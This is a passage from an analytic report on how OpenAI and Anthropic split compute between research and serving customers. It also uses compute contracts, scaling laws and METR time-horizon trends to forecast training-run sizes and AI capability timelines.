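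Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 as $16.3 billion, and a projection reported by The Information put R&D at about $9 billion. Zitron's figure for inference is again higher, at $8.67 billion for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matched the third, inference would have cost about $12.3 billion for the year, three-quarters of the reported total. That total may be too low. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft alone, although some of that was Microsoft's share of revenue. A roughly even split between R&D and inference is a reasonable central estimate, but the error could be large.

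### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus provides a more reliable total, with compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), so serving customers cost less than $3 billion.

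Another circulating figure, $9.7 billion for Anthropic's R&D compute in the same six months, can't be right because it exceeds the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure. The figure may instead be total R&D spending, including salaries, or Anthropic's total expenses for 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about $9.7 billion.

The cost of serving customers seems to have fallen sharply relative to sales. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025, and at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figure from a reported profit margin. But such a large drop would explain how revenue could grow so quickly without taking most of the chips away from research.

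Anthropic may have spent a larger share of its compute money on serving customers in the third quarter than in the first half. It rented SpaceX's machines mainly to serve subscribers, and the $3.75 billion quarterly fee equals 38% of its compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter. If those machines ran only inference, the share spent on customers rose.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

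These percentages cover only R&D, so they don't show how much compute went to customers. They also describe a single week, and a large training run that started or finished that week could have changed them considerably. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill averaged about $760 million a week. If 60% of that was for R&D, safety work cost about $27 million a week and AI-driven R&D about $55 million.

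Compute is also a poor measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The same article reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. To estimate the share, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks into categories and had Claude assess how much of each kind of work AI performed. Unlike the 12%, the 26% is a share of work rather than compute, so it could include many tasks that need few chips, such as writing code or analyzing results.

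### When research looks like inference

Modern training includes a lot of inference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the lab adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely. The model has to write out each attempt, just as it writes an answer for a customer. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume much lower chip utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

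Labs also use models to produce training data. If a large model writes a million worked solutions for a smaller one to learn from, that compute could count as inference, as part of the smaller model's training, or as general research. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute that trained the larger one.

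Research agents make the categories even harder to separate. An agent designing an experiment at Anthropic generates text in the same way as a customer's agent fixing a website. The experiment may then use thousands of chips for training.

A hypothetical lab with 100,000 chips shows how much the definition matters.

| Use | Chips | Generates text with a finished or partly trained model? |
|---|---|---|
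| Serving customers | 40,000 | Yes |
| Research agents | 10,000 | Yes |
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | 20,000 | Yes |
| Writing training data | 5,000 | Yes |
| Pretraining, model updates and other experiments | 25,000 | No |

This lab uses 40% of its chips for customers and 60% for R&D, but it uses 75% for inference because some of its R&D is inference. This overlap could also explain part of the gap between Zitron's figures and Epoch AI's, if Microsoft's inference bills included charges for text that OpenAI generated for research.

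In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload. Their example separates inference for customers from inference inside the company. They warn that a basic version of the system would not stop a determined lab from disguising research as something else, but think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%.

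### Moving chips between uses

Most AI chips can run either a training program or a finished model, so a lab can switch them between the two by loading different software. For example, if customers need 60,000 chips in the afternoon and 35,000 at night, the lab can use the other 25,000 for research every night. Reinforcement learning attempts and small experiments suit this because researchers can stop and restart them.

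Large pretraining runs need many thousands of chips with fast connections to one another for weeks or months, whereas a lab can serve customers from many separate sites. So a lab can easily switch a training cluster to serving customers, but it can't easily combine scattered inference machines into one large training cluster. Some hardware is also less flexible, such as the Cerebras machines that OpenAI ordered for fast inference.

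A lab may not control all of the compute that runs its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to move the compute behind such services to research. It estimates that they used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Contracts with customers can also limit how much compute a lab can move to research, if the lab has promised a certain speed or availability.

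Within these limits, a lab can quickly change how it splits its compute for commercial or political reasons. Dean and Larsen want labs to slow AI development by moving chips from research to customers. In their illustration, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. The lab could keep all its compute contracts and still do less than a third as much of this research.

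Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. Researchers who produce twice as many ideas need more chips to test them, or most of the extra ideas will have to wait. If this is right, labs that automate research may keep a large share of their compute for R&D even while sales grow.

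### Why spending on training and inference should be comparable

A lab can often get the same performance by using more compute for training and less each time the model is used, or the reverse. For example, it can train a small model for longer than usual until it matches a larger model that takes more compute to run. Or it can leave the model unchanged, have it generate many answers, and pick the best one.

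Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference because they can trade one for the other. If a lab uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training would let it cut inference tenfold, it could get the same performance with 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101. Shifting the balance further in either direction would then raise the total.

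More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute (T) by 10^β lets a lab divide inference compute (I) by 10^α without losing performance. For a very small step in that direction, the extra training costs an amount proportional to βT and the saving on inference is proportional to αI. At the cheapest combination the two are equal, so

T/I = α/β

If using ten times more training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, α is 2 and β is 1, and the lab should put two-thirds of its compute into training and one-third into inference. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β differ by at least a factor of ten. Epoch AI thinks the evidence on known techniques points to a ratio much closer to one.

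The argument assumes that the lab can predict demand and that the tradeoff still works at its current spending levels. The tradeoff could stop working once a lab has used every known method of making inference cheaper, and growing demand could then push spending on inference far above spending on training. A new company may also have far fewer customers than it hopes to have, which could explain why Z.ai spent 20 times as much on R&D as on inference.

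The argument also covers only the training of models that customers use, which is just part of R&D. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs, and nearly three times as much on total R&D as on inference. Final-run spending and total R&D spending were both within a factor of four of inference spending, so the theory gives a rough idea of the split but isn't precise enough to forecast next year's.

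### GPT-5: a larger budget and a smaller run

OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

Until about September 2024, labs typically used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a lab reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab that had needed to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training.

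OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But large models are slower and more expensive to run during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality tasks. It was also under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This made the final training run cheaper, but not necessarily GPT-5's development as a whole, because the new methods needed a lot of experimentation.

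Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and any further growth would require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless labs ran short of good data and tasks.

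### Training runs since GPT-5

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

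With the assumptions in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, or 2.5% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Lower utilization during reinforcement learning would raise the cost, but even at $600 million the run would be less than 7% of the bill.

By the same method, GPT-4.5's training run in 2024 used around 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were therefore probably trained with less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 about two years earlier. Meanwhile, Anthropic's compute spending rose from $2.5 billion in all of 2024 to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

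Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the modest size of these runs to rapid progress in algorithms. Kaplan also published scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index, where GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 149, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining. The test conditions differed, but the result fits Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5.

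McCandlish's statement covers only "most" released models, so some training runs may have been larger. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's charts also include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. Nesov also mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic delayed until January 2027, apparently as a voluntary step toward slowing frontier development, and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, training runs are about to grow again, but later than one would have expected from the growth in spending.

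None of this shows whether Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 is correct. OpenAI's published data show that its models' ability to predict text after pretraining has improved much faster since the start of 2026. Larger training runs, better algorithms or both could explain this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out a growing part of training.

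### Using a commitment to forecast research, deployment and the largest run

A forecaster can estimate a lab's compute spending on deployment from its expected revenue, then treat the rest of the compute budget as R&D. Suppose Anthropic earns $100 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and spends only the $70.7 billion it has already committed for that period, all on compute.

| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | Inference | Left for R&D |
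|---|---|---|
| 18 cents, the maximum for the first half of 2026 | $18 billion | $53 billion |
| 35 cents | $35 billion | $36 billion |
| 60 cents, the estimate for 2025 | $60 billion | $11 billion |

The commitment is the same in all three cases, but R&D spending varies almost fivefold. The first two rows are more plausible than the third because the 2026 data are newer and come from a company filing. In those two rows, half to three-quarters of the compute goes to R&D, close to the range for OpenAI and Anthropic in the earlier table. But a forecaster should update the estimate whenever Anthropic reveals more about the cost of serving customers, since a modest change in that cost can affect research more than a new contract.

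The commitment is much weaker evidence of the size of the largest training run. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1% of Anthropic's bill for the first nine months of 2026. Those shares of $70.7 billion range from about $0.7 billion to $4 billion. Nesov's guess for the delayed run comes to about $3.4 billion at the same $2 per chip-hour.

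Anthropic already has enough hardware for a run of that size. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At 25% utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 10 days and 1.5 × 10^27 in about five months. So even before most of the new contracts deliver chips, the size of Anthropic's next run depends more on its research methods, data and willingness to go ahead than on how much compute it has agreed to buy.

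## From commitments to a forecast of capability

OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Forecasting capability from that requires estimating how many chips the power will run, how much of their time will go to research and to the largest training run, and how much better the resulting model will be.

### From 12 GW to one training run

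For illustration, Epoch AI takes "low double-digit" to mean 12 GW by the end of 2027. Its estimates of OpenAI's chips imply about 640,000 H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2024 and 920,000 a year later, or 1.4 times as many. Compute per gigawatt has risen at a similar rate at the largest individual data centers. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every 10 months. If compute per gigawatt keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, 12 GW will power 21.6 million H100e at the end of 2027, about 12 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

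OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and two more years at that rate would multiply it by about 16. Using the internal forecast instead lowers that estimate by about a fifth.

The next table applies three ranges to the 12 GW. The delivery range assumes that capacity grows steadily from 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 and arrives on time, three months late or six months late. The R&D range covers most estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. For the largest run, 2% of R&D is roughly the share that a 10^26 FLOP run took at Anthropic in 2026, and 12.5% is close to the share that Z.ai used for all its final runs.

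| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2027 | 8.1 GW | 9.9 GW | 12 GW | 1.5 |
| Share used for R&D | 33% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Largest run's share of R&D | 2% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.25 |
| Largest run | 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 16 × 10^27 FLOP | 21 |

The last row assumes a year of use at 25% of the chips' peak speed. The middle estimate is about 22 times the compute of GPT-4.5's final run. As a check, the same method applied to OpenAI's 2024 chips and spending gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The estimate from the model's likely chip count and training time is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

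If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, the errors multiply, which is why the bottom row spans a factor of 21. That would be bad luck. If the errors are independent and each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, they combine like this:

log of combined range = √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2.25)² + (ln 6.25)²] ≈ 2.04

The 80% range for the largest run is roughly 1.3 to 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of about 7.7 (a logarithm of 2.04). The run's share of R&D accounts for about 80% of the combined variance and late delivery for only 4%, so knowing the exact delivery date would narrow the range only from 7.7-fold to 7.4-fold.

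The errors may be correlated, though. If chips arrive late while demand is strong, OpenAI might serve its customers first, and research would get a smaller share of the reduced compute.

The 12 GW is a reasonable basis for forecasting OpenAI's total compute, which depends mostly on delivery, but a poor one for forecasting its largest model.

### The same forecast in dollars

OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. If spending then grows 65% a year, as its July plan implies, it will reach about $83 billion in 2027. At the middle shares in the table, the largest run would get $2.1 billion.

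How much computing that buys depends on the price. OpenAI's 2025 bill works out to about $1.75 per H100e-hour, based on the average number of chips it used.

| Price in 2027 | Per H100e-hour | Average compute for $83 billion | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt costs the same as in 2025, but newer chips do more with it | $0.91 | 10.4 million H100e | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Computing costs the same as in 2025 | $1.75 | 5.4 million H100e | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
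| Computing costs 30% more than in 2025 | $2.27 | 4.1 million H100e | 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

Prices alone produce a 2.5-fold range, wider than the range from late delivery. They could plausibly fall or rise. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which should make computing cheaper. But scarcity pushed rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026.

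A lab with an old long-term contract still pays the old price, while a lab that buys at short notice pays the new one. Higher spending can therefore mean more chips or higher prices. OpenAI's threefold increase in spending in 2026 would buy about four times as much computing if costs fell as usual, but only 2.4 times as much if OpenAI paid 30% more for all its computing.

Dollar totals also don't show when the money would be spent. On the 12 GW path, OpenAI would use an average of about 14 million H100e in 2027, more than in any row of the table. Most of the difference comes from the table's assumption that spending grows at a constant rate. Renting the 8.75 GW that OpenAI would average that year would cost about $114 billion at 2025 prices, so OpenAI would have to spend earlier than constant growth implies.

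### How forecasters get from compute to capability

The oldest method uses scaling laws. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Across many model sizes it follows a curve of roughly this form:

loss = L + a/C^b

The formula error = L + aC^(−b) relates a model's error to its training compute, C. L is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate a and b from smaller runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by 11%.

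A developer can use this to predict a planned model's loss quite accurately, but loss is not the same as usefulness. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

Many forecasters therefore use "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year by multiplying the growth in hardware quality, investment and algorithmic efficiency. To measure the software part, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models from different years on one capability scale. Researchers can then see how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one, or how much more capable models became with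 the same compute.

Another approach measures practical work instead of loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one-half. A two-hour horizon means the model has even odds of completing tasks that take a newly hired expert about two hours, however long the model itself works.

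### A model of progress under slower compute growth

The most direct attempt to link time horizons to compute comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by a software factor A, and that software improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that further improvements get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, software eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E does. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, then

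growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute counts twice in this model, because labs use it both to train models and to discover better software.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.8 months. That matches the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

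Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether γ stays constant as models get bigger. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models differ in size but are trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size against training data. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models and they tested only two families.

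They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projection from September 2025, in which compute growth slows around 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening for large models is real, the delays get much longer, and the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two.

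Those dates are based on an outdated press report of OpenAI's computing costs, which gave $350 billion, well under half of the $856 billion in OpenAI's July 2026 presentation. The relationship between compute and progress matters more than the dates, and it rests on the strong assumption that research is limited by compute and not by the supply of researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by 45%. Adding AI systems that do the work of researchers could make a large difference, but Whitfill and colleagues exclude that case.

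### Does software progress need more compute?

If software improved independently of compute purchases, a lab that stopped buying chips would still get better models at a predictable rate. The data on past software progress are too imprecise to show whether it does. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better software cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

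Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times less than a frontier model, and the slower rate may result from that small scale.

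*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If most improvements are like these, a lab has to keep increasing its compute to get the full benefit of its own research.

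Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, disagrees about how much this matters. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of compute on a small run and makes a very large one four times as efficient. Comparing methods from ten years apart at today's scale credits software with gains that nobody could have achieved on the smaller computers of the time. But companies probably measure software progress every few months at the scale they already use, where this distortion is small. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

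*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares companies, gives compute more weight. It finds that greater training compute explains 80–90% of differences in performance at the frontier, although the best companies also need much less compute than others to reach a given level of performance below it. Frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold in the paper's data, enough to outweigh almost any other influence. The result fits 2026 less well, because some Claude models advanced the frontier that year, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

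### METR's findings of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

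Whitfill and colleagues' formula can't easily account for a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Under the old relationship between compute and horizon, a lab's compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, which means perhaps fivefold growth in computing power once better chips are included. If compute grew fourfold a year, software efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. It is more likely that the relationship has changed, because reinforcement learning produces longer horizons than pretraining did from the same compute.

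The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizon is harder to interpret outside the test. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on actual work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. If that gap stayed constant,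 real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark overstates both the level of capability and the speed of progress.

Pretraining progress has sped up too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster. Under a scaling law, steady compute growth would make the decline slow gradually.

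The break may simply reflect OpenAI catching up on pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. If so, the fast rate will last only until OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the acceleration in AI research. He mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

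Broader measures of capability show no such break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures.

gw's explanation implies that a lab can hold compute for a long time before it learns to use it well, and then improve suddenly. A forecaster who expected OpenAI's growing capacity to improve its pretraining in 2024 and 2025 would have been wrong in both years and too cautious in 2026.

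### AI systems that speed up AI research

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

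The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, without much help from AI in its research. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. Tadepalli favors a third explanation, growth in Anthropic's R&D compute. All three explanations could be true at once, so the doubling is an upper limit on what AI assistance has contributed so far.

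Forecasters disagree most about what happens if AI takes over nearly all AI research. More efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above one, each round of improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

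That calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor, labor accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI. With an r of 0.95, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experimental compute would produce only about 0.64 doublings of efficiency (0.95 × 0.67), and the process would slow down. With an r of 1.9, it would produce about 1.3 doublings, and the process would accelerate.

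The available data can't determine which case applies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. One version of its model treats them as good substitutes. Another uses the same few data points but assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, and in that version extra labor adds almost nothing without extra compute.

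*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that AI systems doing research will be good at improving benchmark scores but poor at making major breakthroughs. METR's results on judgment tasks are consistent with this, although an AI system optimizing a benchmark might still find something more general by accident.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the speed of progress as the research productivity of current AI models multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The most capable AI in the paper's model does research ten times as fast as the first system that fully automates coding, using the same compute. With compute doubling every six months, the first half of the progress between those two levels takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

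In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lab whose compute stops growing eventually stops improving, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* it keeps improving and even speeds up, because better models make better researchers. A forecaster has to choose between these accounts before deciding how much weight to give a compute contract as evidence.

### Must compute growth slow down?

Epoch AI argues that the leading labs can't keep quadrupling their compute for long. Their compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI chips. If two labs together start with a fifth of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

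Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or around 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Other trends also suggest that growth will slow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Labs have also made training runs 1.4 times longer each year, which supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects labs to reach that limit around 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022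 to 2026, and argues that this rate won't last through the decade. Weak sales could bring the slowdown forward, since companies would cut investment sharply if it failed to earn revenue, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

OpenAI's targets imply that its computing power will grow more slowly. Going from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 means increasing power capacity by 36% a year. With improving chips, computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year, down from fourfold in 2025.

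Even if spending stops growing, the stock of compute keeps growing, only more slowly. Suppose the world's stock of chips has just tripled to 100 units, so that 67 are new, and spending then stays flat. Chips improve by 30% a year, so the industry adds 87 units in the first year, 113 in the second and 147 in the third. If no old chips retire, the stock reaches about 446, compared with 2,700 if it had kept tripling every year. Epoch AI also points out that labs can keep training new models and improving their methods with a fixed amount of compute, so it sees no reason to expect a "wall".

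The next table extends the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 to the end of 2030. It uses two versions of Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule and assumes that the leading models track OpenAI's compute. For comparison, a person works about 2,000 hours a year.

| Relationship between compute and horizon | Compute keeps growing fourfold a year | Compute follows OpenAI's targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025: fourfold growth doubles the horizon every 7 months | 3,500 hours | 450 hours |
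| November 2026: fourfold growth doubles it every 3.6 months | 340,000 hours | 6,500 hours |

These are rough extrapolations, and a task of 340,000 hours, or 170 years of one person's work, is far beyond anything METR could test. Still, the slowdown in OpenAI's targets divides the forecast horizon by about 8 in the first row and 52 in the second. Even when compute follows the targets, the choice of row changes the forecast by a factor of 14. If AI-assisted research has made progress less dependent on compute, the forecasts in the right-hand column are too low.

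### Two timelines

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in capability will take AI past every human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

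The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. On that view, the feedback from better models to faster research matters more than the next several gigawatts of compute. The forecast would be weaker if nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, or if experiments need much more compute as models grow.

Compute was more central to Erdil's earlier thinking. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Erdil and two colleagues discussed a 10,000-fold increase in compute by the end of the decade. They also discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects. Someone who takes that paradox seriously can expect enormous growth in compute and still put full automation well after 2030. In that case, a slowdown in chip production around 2030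 would delay the remaining progress, but it would come too late to affect a forecast for 2027.

Compute contracts signed in 2026 are of limited use for testing either the 2027 or the 2040 timeline. Companies had already installed or ordered most of the chips that will matter in 2027, so only a long delay in delivery would change that forecast much. Labs have signed almost nothing that covers 2040 except long-term deals for power and buildings. The contracts are most relevant to forecasts for 2028 to 2031, when much of the contracted capacity is due and OpenAI's plans imply slower growth.

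## Who ends up with the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed most of the known contracts for AI computing, but they probably used less than a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share of the contracts suggests that they will soon control nearly all AI compute, while their share of use suggests that they are large customers in a much bigger market.

### Shares of contracts and shares of compute

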